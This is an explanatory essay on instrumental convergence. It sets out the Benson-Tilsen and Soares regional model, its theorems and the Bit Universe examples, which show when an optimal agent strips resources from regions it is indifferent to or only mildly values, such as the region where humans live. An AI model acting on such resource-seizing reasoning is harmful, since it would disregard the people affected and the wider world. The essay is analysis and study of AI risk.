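# Instrumental convergence for agents whose goals range over entire world-histories

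## What is a goal that ranges over a whole world-history?

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same means. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with a final one. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gives the example of filing a tax return. Hardly anyone values a tax return for its own sake, but someone who wants to raise a family and someone who wants to sail round the world both file one, because not filing would cause trouble that interferes with either plan.

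Most of the interest in the claim comes from artificial intelligence, where the means in question include money, computing power, matter and energy. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In a conference talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he listed space, time, free energy and matter as the basic resources and argued that having more of them helps with almost any goal. A later restatement, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), works through his standard example, a robot that plays chess. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money for chess books and tutors, so it forms subgoals of getting both. Since its goal concerns only chess, it has no reason of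 its own to avoid breaking into computers or robbing banks.

Bostrom put the idea more cautiously, as a thesis about "instrumental values". Some of these are convergent, in the sense that attaining them would raise the chance of the agent's goal being realised for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations. Many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. His candidates are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better cognition, better technology and more resources. He also allows for exceptions: an agent that lacks cheap technology for acquiring resources, or that arrives after competitors have taken them all, may find acquisition not worth the cost. (Later writers often speak of "power" instead. As *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) points out, that concept plays little explicit role in either Omohundro or Bostrom.)

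The instrumental convergence thesis covers "a wide range of final goals" without specifying the range. Playing chess and making paperclips are familiar kinds of goals, in which the agent wants the world to contain more of something. Whether the thesis holds for other kinds depends on what a goal can be about, and decision theory places surprisingly few limits on that.

### Outcomes, lotteries and utilities

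The standard framework starts with a set of outcomes, exactly one of which will come about. A lottery assigns a probability to each outcome, with the probabilities summing to 1. An agent's choices are choices between lotteries, because an agent rarely knows for certain what its action will lead to. A utility function gives each outcome a number, and the expected utility of a lottery is the average of those numbers weighted by probability:

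EU(L) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ)

Suppose an agent assigns utilities of 0, 6 and 10 to three outcomes. A fair coin toss between the best and the worst has an expected utility of 5, so the agent prefers a guarantee of the middle outcome.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences rank lotteries by expected utility if they meet four conditions. Completeness requires that, for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity rules out preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Continuity requires that if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some gamble between A and C is as good as B. Independence requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, at the same odds, doesn't change the agent's preference between them.

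People often add that an agent that can't be described as maximising expected utility will end up with strategies that are worse by its own standards. *There are no coherence theorems* argues that no theorem establishes this. We don't need to settle this here, because the difficulty about resources arises even for an agent that does maximise expected utility.

None of the four conditions specifies what an outcome is. An outcome could be a world-state, which is how the world is at one moment, or a world-history, which is a complete course of events from start to finish, including what the agent does. Richard Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, stresses that no coherence theorem requires outcomes to be world-states, and that it takes a separate argument to show that a capable agent would care about states and not histories.

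Whether outcomes are states or whole histories changes which behaviour looks irrational. In his talk, Omohundro describes someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. This person drives in circles, wasting time and energy without getting anywhere better by their own standards. Omohundro's diagnosis assumes that outcomes are states such as "being in Memphis". Ngo discusses a similar loop through three Californian cities at $50 a leg and observes that, if outcomes are whole histories, the traveller may value histories that contain a round trip. Such preferences are ordinary. In an essay from AI Impacts, a group that studies the likely effects of advanced AI, an airline boasts that it has money-pumped a passenger, who is not at all worried.

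In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Steven Byrnes gives the example of a restaurant customer who keeps paying a cent to swap one pizza for another, in a cycle. The customer is wasting money if they care about which pizza they end up eating, but if they enjoy making the waiter run back and forth to the kitchen, the payments are an effective way to buy cheap entertainment.

### From final states to whole histories

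A very small world helps separate the possibilities. It contains one lamp, which is off at first, and lasts for three time steps. At each step the agent presses the switch (which toggles the lamp), waits, or waves. Waving has no effect on the lamp. After each step, the agent sees whether the lamp is on.

Take three histories:

- **A:** wait, wait, wait. The lamp is off, off, off.
- **B:** press, press, wait. The lamp is on, off, off.
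- **C:** press, wait, press. The lamp is on, on, off.

All three histories end in the same state, so an agent that wants the lamp off at the end has no preference among them. An agent that gets one point for every step with the lamp on scores them 0, 1 and 2. An agent that wants the lamp on at exactly one step scores them 0, 1 and 0. No sum of scores for individual steps can reproduce the last agent's preferences. The agent prefers having the lamp on at either step alone to having it off at both, so the sum would have to be higher still with the lamp on at both steps. But the agent rates that no better than having it off at both.

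These agents illustrate the first three rows below, where s, o and a are the state, observation and action at each step.

| Kind of goal | What the utility depends on | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final state | s₃ alone | The lamp is off at the end |
| Sum over times | r₁(s₁) + r₂(s₂) + r₃(s₃) | One point per step with the lamp on |
| Observation history | Any function of o₁, o₂, o₃ | The lamp is on at exactly one step |
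| Action-observation history | Any function of a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, a₃, o₃ | The agent waves at every step |
| World-history | Anything that happens | A lamp the agent can't see stays off throughout |

The agent can draw more distinctions further down the table. There are 2 final states, 8 possible sequences of observations and 27 possible sequences of actions. Waving three times and waiting three times are identical in the third row, because the lamp stays off either way. They differ only in the fourth row. If somebody else controls a second lamp behind a wall, that lamp also has 8 possible patterns, so there are 27 × 8 = 216 world-histories.

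If the agent sees the whole world, each row includes the rows above it, and the last two rows contain the same goals. If some facts are hidden, a row may not include all the rows above it. For example, a final-state goal can depend on the lamp behind the wall, and no function of the agent's observations can express that goal.

The top row is a common choice in formal work. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models the universe as divided into regions that an agent can draw resources from, and it sets the value of a history equal to the value of its final state. These goals are a much narrower class than the framework allows.

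How narrow the restriction to goals about states is depends on how much a "state" includes. Suppose the lamp came with a logbook that recorded every press, wait and wave. The state at the third step would then contain the whole history, so any goal about histories could be expressed as a goal about the final state. Ngo raises the same problem for the round trip. The traveller who gets back to San Francisco is slightly older and remembers the journey, so strictly speaking they have not returned to the state they left. The restriction rules out goals only once somebody specifies which features of a state matter to the agent.

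Byrnes draws the line in a different place, and his version is probably more useful for thinking about plans. He asks whether an agent chooses a course of action only by how the world is after that course is over (ideally long after), or also by what happens along the way. By this definition, an agent that cares what the universe is like in both 3000 AD and 4000 AD still cares only about future states, because both dates lie far beyond whatever it is doing now. So a goal can involve several times and still behave, for planning purposes, much like a final-state goal. The restaurant customer's goal doesn't behave this way, because the waiter's running happens during the plan. The distinction blurs for an agent that never stops acting, since no moment comes after its course of action.

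### Ordinary goals that concern histories

Some people have goals like those in the lower rows of the table, and Ngo gives two examples.

The first is a writer who wants somebody to read their book in every one of the next thousand years. No snapshot of the world shows whether the writer has succeeded, because even in the final year, the records of who read the book in the 400th year may be lost or forged. If the writer means the goal strictly, it isn't a sum over years either. A sum would count 999 years with a reader as a near-total success, but a single year without one defeats the goal.

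Ngo credits the second example to Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher. In it, a musician wants to play all of a great song. Playing only the final note while falsely believing they had played the rest would not achieve this goal, even though their memories and the last sound in the room might be the same as if they had played it all.

Ngo himself raises a technical objection. If the laws of physics are reversible, the present state of the universe in principle fixes everything that came before it, so a snapshot does contain the answer about the book. He replies that expectations about the behaviour of advanced AI shouldn't depend on very low-level features of physics. He adds that if the objection did work, goals over states would have every problem that goals over histories have. That seems right because, as in the logbook example, a sufficiently detailed state contains the same information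 as a history.

Ngo also suggests that people who judge actions by duty or virtue are better described as caring about trajectories than about states, and that almost everyone does this to some extent. A promise-keeper, for example, wants to have kept the promise, which is different from wanting the world to look as it would if they had. These examples don't depend on the post's two formal definitions of coherence, one for each reading of "outcome". Ngo later added a note saying he was no longer confident that those definitions were useful, though he stood by the post's broad thrust.

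### Any behaviour maximises some history goal

Allowing goals over histories has a price. Pick any behaviour at all, let h* be the history that it produces, and define

U(h) = 1 if h = h*, and U(h) = 0 for every other history.

In the lamp world, waving three times is optimal for the function that gives 1 to that history and 0 to the other 26. Pressing, waving and pressing again is optimal for a different function, which gives 1 to the history with those actions and 0 to the rest.

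The construction needs only a small change when the world is partly random. The agent can't guarantee one particular history, but its policy (the rule that fixes what it does in each situation) still determines a set of histories, those in which every action is the one the policy prescribes. If each history in that set has a utility of 1 and every other history has 0, the policy has an expected utility of exactly 1, the maximum, and any policy with some chance of acting differently gets less. Ngo states the construction in this form and concludes that no set of observed choices can count as incoherent once outcomes are whole histories.

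A goal over world-histories can make a chosen behaviour the only optimal one, but a goal over final states can't. If a final-state goal gives every outcome the same utility, the chosen behaviour is optimal, but so is every other behaviour. Of the 27 action sequences in the lamp world, 14 leave the lamp off at the end, and a final-state goal has to score all 14 alike, so it can't make waving the only optimal behaviour.

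The construction applies to far more than agents. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* observes that every object in the universe perfectly maximises the function that assigns 1 to the actual consequences of its behaviour and 0 to any others. A rock, for example, maximises its function by lying still. Alex Turner, who has worked on formal theories of power-seeking, said in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that people trivially maximise a function that is 1 if the history of the universe turns out as it did. He did not think this was a good way to describe what people are like.

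Shah used the construction in 2018 against a popular argument about AI risk. The argument is roughly that a highly intelligent system will not make choices that are bad by its own standards, so it will act as an expected utility maximiser, and expected utility maximisers pursue resources and resist being switched off. Shah objects to the last step. As Byrnes summarises it, an agent that acts optimally on preferences over universe-histories can display any external behaviour. Even a robot that just twitches maximises expected utility for a suitably chosen utility function. So you cannot infer whether a system will gather resources just from knowing that it maximises expected utility.

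The construction shows only that a function exists for every behaviour. It doesn't show that anyone would build an agent with such a function, or that the function would be useful for describing one. It can't help you predict what the agent will do next, because you have to know what the agent does before you can write the function down. The comment about objects makes a related reply to Shah: whenever modelling something as an expected utility maximiser is actually a good idea, its behaviour will seem goal-directed, at least to whoever is doing the modelling. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* also starts from Shah's observation, which it notes others had made before him, but argues that considerations of coherence still push agents towards goal-directedness.

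Neither reply closes the logical gap. The twitching robot and the writer with the thousand-year book both have goals over histories. If the robot's utility is 1 for exactly the twitches it makes, it gains nothing from money or electricity beyond what those twitches use up. The writer could use printing presses, archives, an endowment and a few centuries of political stability. Both goals are in the same row of the table, so knowing that a goal ranges over histories isn't enough to distinguish them. We need some further assumption about a history goal before we can use it to predict anything about resources.

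## How does the regional model prove that an agent will take resources from places it does not care about?

Benson-Tilsen and Soares further assume that the agent scores a history only by its final state, and that it scores that state by adding up a score for each place. They use this model to examine a common reply to Omohundro and Bostrom, that a powerful AI system with no interest in humans would leave them alone because there is plenty of matter and energy elsewhere. Checking that reply requires a universe with distinct places, an agent that cares about only some of them, and resources that the agent can carry between them.

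They don't present their theorems as deep mathematics, and they expect anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious to find the theorems trivial. The proofs are short, but the formal version shows exactly which assumptions the conclusion needs. The model also stands somewhat apart from the later literature. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, notes that most other theorems on the subject build on a framework that Alex Turner and colleagues introduced in 2021.

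### Regions, resources and strategies

The universe has n regions, and time passes in steps. Each region is always in one of a finite number of states. At every step the agent chooses an action for each region, and a transition function Tᵢ determines the state of region i at the next step:

next state of region i = Tᵢ(aᵢ, sᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the agent's action in region i and sᵢ is the region's current state. The formula is deterministic, so each strategy leads to exactly one history. It includes no terms for other regions, so an action in one region never directly changes another.

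The agent has a pool of resources. At each step it allocates some of them to regions, and no resource can go to two regions at once. What the agent can do in a region depends on what it has allocated there (it can't drill without a drill). One action, HALT, is always available, even with no resources. Each action then yields a set of resources, which may include some, all or none of the resources that the agent put in, and perhaps new ones. The pool at the next step is

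new pool = unallocated resources ∪ yield from region 1 ∪ … ∪ yield from region n

where ∪ means that the sets are merged. (Since the pool is a set, two units of energy have to count as two different resources.) The pool is the only link between regions. If the agent digs up coal in one region and burns it in another, the first region has affected the second, but only because the coal passed through the agent's hands.

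Resources in this model include much more than matter and energy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares represent a technology as a resource that gives the agent new actions for converting other resources. They suggest modeling space travel by giving the agent only ineffective actions in distant regions until it has obtained and spent the resources the journey requires.

A strategy specifies the agent's actions and resource allocations in every region from the first step to the last, when the agent halts everywhere. It is feasible if the agent allocates only resources it has at that step, and if those allocations make the chosen actions available. A partial strategy does the same for only some of the regions.

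### How the agent scores a history

Each region has its own utility function, and the agent's overall utility is the sum:

U(history) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

In this formula, s₁ to sₙ are the regions' final states. The agent carries out a feasible strategy with the highest possible utility. Such a strategy always exists because there are finitely many final states. There may be several, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares don't say which one the agent picks. Their theorems concern the whole set of optimal strategies.

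This is a very restricted way of ranking histories. If a region spends a thousand steps in ruins and ends up in perfect order, the agent rates that history as highly as one in which the region was in perfect order throughout. The agent also cannot object to an action as such, so it can object to theft only if the theft leaves some region in a worse final state.

The theorems do not apply to the twitching robot or the writer with the thousand-year book, because neither one's goal depends only on the final state.

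*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) describes a slightly different version of the model, in which the agent adds up utility over all time steps as well as all regions. In the original, only the last step counts. The two agents may prefer different strategies, because an agent that adds up utility over time wants its improvements early. The proofs below work for either version.

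### Null actions and cheap lunches

The theorems need a few definitions. Region i is the region that the agent might take resources from.

- The agent is *indifferent* to region i if Uᵢ is the same for every state of that region.
- A *null action* yields nothing beyond what the agent put in. It may yield less. A non-null action yields at least one resource that the agent didn't put in.
- An action *preserves resources* if everything the agent put in comes back.
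- A *cheap lunch* is a partial strategy for one region in which every action preserves resources and at least one action is non-null.
- A *free lunch* is a cheap lunch that uses no resources from outside the region.
- A cheap lunch is *compatible* with a strategy if it borrows only resources that the strategy isn't using in other regions at the time. If the agent has three batteries and needs two of them elsewhere, a compatible lunch can borrow one.

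Null actions can still change a region greatly. An agent could flatten a mountain with them, so long as it got nothing out of the rubble. So the theorems are about what an agent takes from a region, not how much it disturbs the region. Taking also includes voluntary trade. Buying ore from the people who live in region i is non-null, because the agent ends up with ore that it didn't put in.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares give solar panels as an example of a cheap lunch, since they take a lot of energy to produce but later return it. Their formal definition is stricter, because it requires every action to return what went into it. A panel that takes ten time steps to return the energy used to make it doesn't count, unless a single time step is long enough to include both the panel's production and the return of that energy. Theorem 2 holds without this requirement, as its proof shows.

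### Why taking the resources costs nothing

Lemma 1 compares a strategy that takes nothing from region i with one that adds a cheap lunch there.

**Lemma 1.** Let b be a feasible strategy with only null actions in region i, and suppose that some cheap lunch in region i is compatible with b. Let c be the strategy that uses this cheap lunch in region i and matches b everywhere else. Then c is feasible. If the agent is indifferent to region i, c has the same utility as b.

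c is infeasible only if the agent runs out of some resource it needs. Let Rₜ be the agent's pool at step t under b, and let Qₜ be its pool under c. To show that the agent never runs out under c, it is enough to show that Qₜ always contains everything in Rₜ.

At the start, the two pools are identical. Suppose the claim holds at step t. Then the agent can make all of b's allocations outside region i, and compatibility ensures that the resources for the lunch are left over. Outside region i, both strategies take the same actions in the same states, so they use the same resources Oₜ and get the same yield Yₜ.

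Inside region i, a null action under b yields at most what the agent put in, so b does no better than if the agent had kept those resources in the pool. The lunch yields at least what the agent put in, so c does no worse than that. In symbols:

Rₜ₊₁ ⊆ (Rₜ − Oₜ) ∪ Yₜ ⊆ (Qₜ − Oₜ) ∪ Yₜ ⊆ Qₜ₊₁

The claim therefore holds at step t + 1 as well, and so at every step. As for utility, every region other than i goes through the same states under both strategies. The final states can differ only in region i, which makes no difference to an agent that is indifferent to it. ∎

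**Theorem 1.** Suppose the agent is indifferent to region i, and some cheap lunch in region i is compatible with an optimal strategy. Then there is an optimal strategy with a non-null action in region i.

If the optimal strategy we started with already has a non-null action there, we're done. If not, Lemma 1 gives us another strategy with the same utility, which is therefore also optimal, and it includes the lunch. ∎

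A free lunch uses no borrowed resources, so it is compatible with every strategy. If region i contains one, then every agent that is indifferent to region i has an optimal strategy that takes something from it, whatever the agent's goals in other regions. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that it may be very difficult to rule out such behaviour. Doing so would at least require checking every partial strategy in the region to show that none is a cheap lunch compatible with an optimal strategy.

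The proof depends on surplus resources being harmless. In the model, the agent can leave anything it doesn't need in the pool, where storage uses no resources and nothing decays. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) states the general principle that a larger set of feasible plans can't lower the best value an agent can attain, unless acquiring the resources brings losses or provokes a response. The definition of a cheap lunch excludes lasting losses within the region. The model doesn't explicitly represent opponents who respond, and it can include other agents only by treating their reactions as part of how a region changes.

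### From "may" to "must"

Theorem 1 can hold for an agent without letting us predict what that agent will do. For example, if an agent is indifferent to every region, all of its feasible strategies are equally good, so some optimal strategies strip region i bare and others halt immediately.

The model yields a prediction only if the resources are useful for something. Let u be the highest total utility that the agent can achieve in the regions other than i if it never gets anything out of region i but can still use the resources it started with.

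**Theorem 2.** Suppose the agent is indifferent to region i. Suppose also that there is a partial strategy b for the other regions, and a cheap lunch in region i compatible with it, such that

1. the lunch provides the extra resources that b needs, by the time b needs them, and
2. b achieves a utility greater than u in the other regions.

Then every optimal strategy has a non-null action in region i.

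For the proof, let v be the utility of region i, which is the same whatever happens there. The agent can carry out the lunch and b together, because the lunch borrows only what b can spare and supplies whatever b lacks. The combined strategy has utility U(b) + v.

Now let e be any strategy with only null actions in region i. Under e the agent gets nothing new out of region i, so it could do everything that e prescribes elsewhere without touching region i at all. It would simply keep the resources that e puts into region i. By the definition of u, then, e achieves at most u in the other regions, and

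U(e) ≤ u + v < U(b) + v

So e is not optimal. This holds for every strategy with only null actions in region i, so all the optimal strategies must have a non-null action there. ∎

The proof uses the cheap lunch only to guarantee that the combined strategy is feasible. Any feasible strategy with a utility above u + v would also work, however the agent obtained the resources. The proof therefore still covers the solar panel that takes ten steps to recover the resources spent on it, provided the agent has enough resources to wait. The proof also relies on utility being a sum over regions, because it splits the total into a part for region i and a part for everywhere else.

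In practice, the theorems differ in whether the agent would give anything up to get the resources. If all we know is that some optimal strategy takes them, the agent might not accept even a tiny loss of utility for the chance to take them. When the conditions of Theorem 2 hold, access to region i is worth at least U(b) − u to the agent, so it would accept any smaller loss of utility in exchange.

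*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* contains a similar pair of results for decision trees, without regions or a resource pool. If one position gives an agent every lottery that another does, plus others, the agent can't do worse there, and for some goals it does better. An agent may be willing to run a risk to reach that position. The proof that practically every agent with non-trivial goals would run a small enough risk requires the stronger condition that the larger set of lotteries extends beyond the smaller one in every direction.

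Theorem 2 still doesn't establish how much an agent will take. One non-null action at one moment is enough to satisfy it, even if that action is a fair purchase. Benson-Tilsen and Soares begin their paper with the stronger claim that intelligent rational agents "will tend to seize all available resources". That claim also requires each additional bit of the region to be useful, and they use a toy example to show how this can happen.

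### The Bit Universe

In the Bit Universe, every region is a row of m bits. Each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for something disordered and useless. At each step, the agent can do two things in each region:

- burn one bit, which permanently turns a 0 or a 1 into an X and yields one unit of energy
- reverse one bit, from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, which costs one unit of energy

The agent wants 1s. Its utility from each region is the region's weight multiplied by the number of 1s there at the end.

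Suppose there are two regions of four bits each, and the agent starts with no energy. Region h has a weight of 0, so the agent does not care about what happens there. Region a has a weight of 1 and starts as 0000.

If the agent leaves region h alone, it has to power its work in region a by burning bits of region a. It burns one bit to reverse another, then does the same with the remaining two. Region a ends as 11XX, with a utility of 2. The agent can't do better, because it must burn one bit for each new 1 and region a has only four bits.

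If it burns all of region h instead, it has four units of energy and can reverse every bit in region a. Region a ends as 1111, with a utility of 4, and region h ends as XXXX. The cases in between are less regular than you might expect:

| Bits of region h burned | A best result for region a | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 11XX | 2 |
| 1 | 11X0 | 2 |
| 2 | 111X | 3 |
| 3 | 1110 | 3 |
| 4 | 1111 | 4 |

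Burning one bit of region h doesn't help. It saves the agent from burning one bit of region a, but the saved bit stays at 0 because the agent has no energy left to reverse it. Burning a second bit of region h provides that energy. The agent can reach 4 only by burning all four bits of region h, so every optimal strategy does this.

Theorem 1 applies because burning a bit requires no resources and yields one unit of energy, which makes it a free lunch. Theorem 2 also applies, since u is 2 and the partial strategy b achieves a utility of 4 by using energy from region h to reverse all four bits of region a.

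If region a starts as 1111 instead, the agent already has a utility of 4 and can't improve on it. Burning region h and hoarding the energy is then optimal, but so is halting at once. Theorem 1 still applies because region h remains a free lunch, but Theorem 2 doesn't, because u is now 4 and no strategy achieves more. In this case, the model doesn't predict whether region h survives.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares consider any such universe in which the agent cares about every region except h and the other regions contain at least m zeros at the start. They prove that every optimal strategy burns all the bits in region h, or all but one.

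To see why, suppose that an optimal strategy leaves two bits of region h unburned. There are two cases:

- Some bit elsewhere is still 0 at the end. The agent could have burned one of the spare bits in region h and used the energy to turn that 0 into a 1.
- No bit elsewhere is still 0. Region h has supplied at most m − 2 units of energy, which isn't enough to reverse m zeros, so the agent must have burned some bit y outside region h. It could have burned a spare bit of region h in place of y. If y is then a 0, the other spare bit provides the energy to turn it into a 1.

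Either way the agent could have done better, so the strategy wasn't optimal after all.

The exception for one bit is a matter of odd and even numbers. If the example had a third region, with a weight of 1 and a starting state of 0111, there would be five zeros. The agent could turn at most four of them into 1s, using either all four bits of region h or three of those bits and one of the zeros.

### Does it matter if there is plenty elsewhere?

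The physicist Frank Tipler had argued that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would have no need to bother humanity. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that abundance elsewhere isn't enough, because an agent that can mine the asteroid belt can also mine the Earth, and it gains from doing both unless stripping the Earth uses more resources than it yields. They find that exception implausible, since each square metre of land receives roughly 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and plants and other biomass hold about another 10⁸ joules per square metre. *New paper*, an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares was executive director, includes the same proviso that the resources gained must be more useful than those used to extract them.

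This reply works for an agent that can always use more, but the theorems don't support it for every agent. If we add a region c, with four bits and a weight of 0, to the two-region example, the agent can burn region c, set region a to 1111 and leave region h untouched. Its utility is then 4, the maximum, so it would gain nothing by burning region h as well. Tipler's argument is right about this agent, at least to the extent that the agent doesn't need to touch region h, though it has no reason to spare region h either. Whether abundance protects a region depends on whether the agent can reach a point where more resources wouldn't help it achieve its goal.

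In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, the agent trades with the people in a region only as long as it gains more by trading than by taking what they have. Others had argued that cooperation is itself a convergent instrumental goal, and in the model this is true when cooperation is the most productive option.

Thorstad accepts that agents with no concern for humanity would treat humanity badly, but doesn't think we needed a model to learn this, and compares it to the way people who care little for coffee beans grind them up every morning. Thorstad thinks a serious argument about AI risk also has to cover agents that do care about us. This is a fair criticism of Theorems 1 and 2, though Theorem 3 extends the result to agents that care somewhat about region i. The criticism doesn't really count against using the model to answer people like Tipler, who expected indifferent agents to stay away.

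### Limits of the model

The agent in the model always finds the best strategy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that this comes close to assuming omniscience, and that no practical algorithm could do it in a realistic environment. They think a powerful system that only approximates a perfect maximiser would very likely take resources from the same regions if it could work out how. But they concede that the model can't be used to predict when a limited agent would start to do this.

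The table for the Bit Universe contains a small example of the problem. An agent that tested burning just one bit of region h would find that the highest utility it could reach was still 2. It might reasonably conclude that region h was useless and never discover that burning four bits doubles its utility.

The agent also exists outside the model's universe. None of the regions contains its body or its computer, so nothing it does can damage it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares note that this makes the model awkward for studying self-preservation and self-improvement. They suggest representing the agent's death with a rule that permanently removes all its effective actions once certain regions enter certain states. To represent computing power, they propose an agent that can normally act only once every hundred turns but can act more often if it acquires the right resources. They call these workarounds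 somewhat ad hoc and would prefer a model in which the agent is part of the environment.

*Questions about "formalizing instrumental goals"* (Neyer, 2022) objects to three simplifications in the model: the agent knows everything, it has no body, and its resources never decay. Each seems harmless alone, but Neyer, a self-described outsider to the field who has worked on data centres at Google, argues that together they hide a serious risk to the agent.

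A real AI system would depend on power stations, spare parts and chip factories, and on the people who run them. It might not know everything it depends on, so it could destroy itself by stripping a region that it turned out to need. Looking after the agents around it might therefore be the safest policy. Neyer also argues that more resources can be a disadvantage, because somebody has to monitor and maintain them.

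In the model's terms, Neyer claims that the human region doesn't offer a cheap lunch, because stripping it would cut off supplies the agent relies on. That is a sensible point about any system that still needs us, but it is less convincing as a permanent safeguard. Richard Ngo replied in a comment on Neyer's post that it seems like a good argument against suddenly killing humans, but not against gradually automating them away. Once the agent has its own factories and repair robots, the human region may offer a cheap lunch.

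Finally, the regions are independent of each other. Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that this isn't entirely realistic, because physics has no built-in boundaries between places. Lemma 1 relies heavily on this assumption, since it requires that nothing the agent does in region i affects the state of any other region.

Suppose that in the two-region example, burning a bit of region h also turned one of the remaining bits of region a into an X, as pollution might. Taking a unit of energy from region h would then use up as much of region a as taking it from region a itself. The agent's best possible utility would be 2 with or without region h, so it would no longer need to take resources from there.

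*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* argues more broadly that a theorem requiring separate regions and particular rules for allocating resources can give only limited support to Bostrom's thesis, because the thesis is about a wide range of situations.

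## What happens if the agent cares about the place it could take from?

Theorem 2 applies only to an agent that doesn't care what happens to region i. Few people would want to build such an agent if they lived in region i. Benson-Tilsen and Soares therefore prove a third theorem, for an agent that cares about region i but could gain more elsewhere than it could lose there.

They measure how much the agent cares by the gap between the best and worst states of the region:

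Δ = (highest value of Uᵢ) − (lowest value of Uᵢ)

An indifferent agent has a Δ of 0. As before, u is the most the agent can achieve in the other regions if it gets nothing from region i, and b is a partial strategy for the other regions that relies on a cheap lunch in region i.

**Theorem 3.** Suppose the conditions of Theorem 2 hold, except that the agent need not be indifferent to region i. If U(b) > u + Δ, then every optimal strategy has a non-null action in region i.

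For the proof, let d be the strategy that combines b with the lunch. However much damage the lunch does, region i still scores at least its lowest value, min, so U(d) is at least U(b) + min.

Now let e be any strategy with only null actions in region i. By the same reasoning as in Theorem 2, e achieves at most u elsewhere. At best, it leaves region i in its best state, which is worth min + Δ. Therefore

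U(e) ≤ u + Δ + min < U(b) + min ≤ U(d)

and e is not optimal. ∎

The proof compares the worst possible result of taking with the best possible result of not taking, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the lunch does only slight damage, or if region i was already in a poor state, the agent may take from it even though U(b) is less than u + Δ.

### A region the agent already likes

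A small change to the Bit Universe, which isn't in the paper, gives a numerical example of Theorem 3. Region a still has a weight of 1 and starts as 0000, and the agent has no energy. Region h now starts as 1111 and has a weight of w > 0, so each 1 that survives there is worth w to the agent.

| Bits of region h burned | Best total utility | If w = 0.25 | If w = 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4w + 2 | 3 | 5 |
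| 1 | 3w + 2 | 2.75 | 4.25 |
| 2 | 2w + 3 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | w + 3 | 3.25 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Stripping region h is better than leaving it alone if 4 > 4w + 2, that is, if w is below 1/2. Burning two bits gives a utility exactly halfway between those of leaving the region alone and stripping it, and burning an odd number wastes a bit. So the agent burns all four bits if w is below 1/2 and none if w is above it. At exactly 1/2, burning none, two or four bits gives the same utility.

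Theorem 3 gives the same threshold. Δ is 4w, u is 2 and U(b) is 4, so the condition is 4 > 2 + 4w. The thresholds match exactly because region h starts in its best possible state and the agent has to ruin it completely to get the full benefit.

The threshold is 1/2, even though a 1 in region h is worth less than a 1 in region a whenever w is below 1. It is lower than 1 because the agent can also get energy from the 0s in region a, which are worth nothing to it as they stand. As before, it needs two bits from region h for each extra 1 in region a, so it gives up 2w to gain 1.

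In Thorstad's restatement of the Bit Universe, the agent can burn only 1s, so the 0s in region a provide no energy. With this restriction, the threshold does rise to 1 if only the final state counts. How much the agent must care about a region to spare it depends on what other resources it could use.

### Stripping a region or remaking it

When w is above 1/2, the agent in this example leaves region *h* unchanged. Yet Benson-Tilsen and Soares write that the agent in the Bit Universe "does not leave region *h* alone", whatever its values are.

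They prove something a little narrower, that region h ends with at most one 0 if w is above 0. This is because an agent with two 0s left in region h could gain w by burning one and using the energy to reverse the other. A region that starts as 1111 meets this condition even if nobody touches it. Their broader remark is true of regions that the agent wants to change, but region h was already the way the agent wanted it.

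The result is very different if region h starts as 0000. There are then eight 0s in the universe, and the agent has to burn one bit for every 0 it reverses, so it can finish with four 1s at most. If w is below 1, it wants all four in region a and burns the whole of region h. If w is above 1, it burns the whole of region a and turns region h into 1111. (If w is exactly 1, it doesn't matter where the 1s go.)

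So an agent with a w of 0.75 would leave 1111 untouched but burn every bit of 0000. The second case also shows that the condition in Theorem 3 isn't necessary. With this weight, u + Δ is 5 and U(b) is 4, so the condition fails, but every optimal strategy still strips region h.

When w is above 1, all the agent's actions in region h are null, because they use up energy without producing any. Theorem 3 therefore doesn't cover this case, even though the agent has reversed every bit in the region.

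Benson-Tilsen and Soares also show that caring more about a region doesn't always protect it. Suppose only three bits are available: a 1 with a weight of 1, a 0 with a weight of 2 and a 0 with a weight of 3. The agent wants to reverse the last bit and must burn one of the other two to do it. If it burns the 1, its utility is 3. If it burns the 0 with a weight of 2, its utility is 4. It burns the bit from the region it cares about more because that bit was in the wrong state.

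They take this to mean that a powerful agent with no preferences about the place where humans live will strip it whenever doing so yields a net gain in resources. An agent that does have preferences about that place will probably interfere heavily to satisfy them. They argue that people are unlikely to be happy with the result in either case, because human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's, and the agent pushes the world to an extreme.

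A region that already suits the agent is an exception, but a rare one if the region is large and its arrangement has nothing to do with the agent's goals. An agent with a positive w can leave region h untouched only if the region starts with at most one 0. That is true of 5 of the 16 possible arrangements of four bits, but of only about one in 10²⁸ arrangements of a hundred bits.

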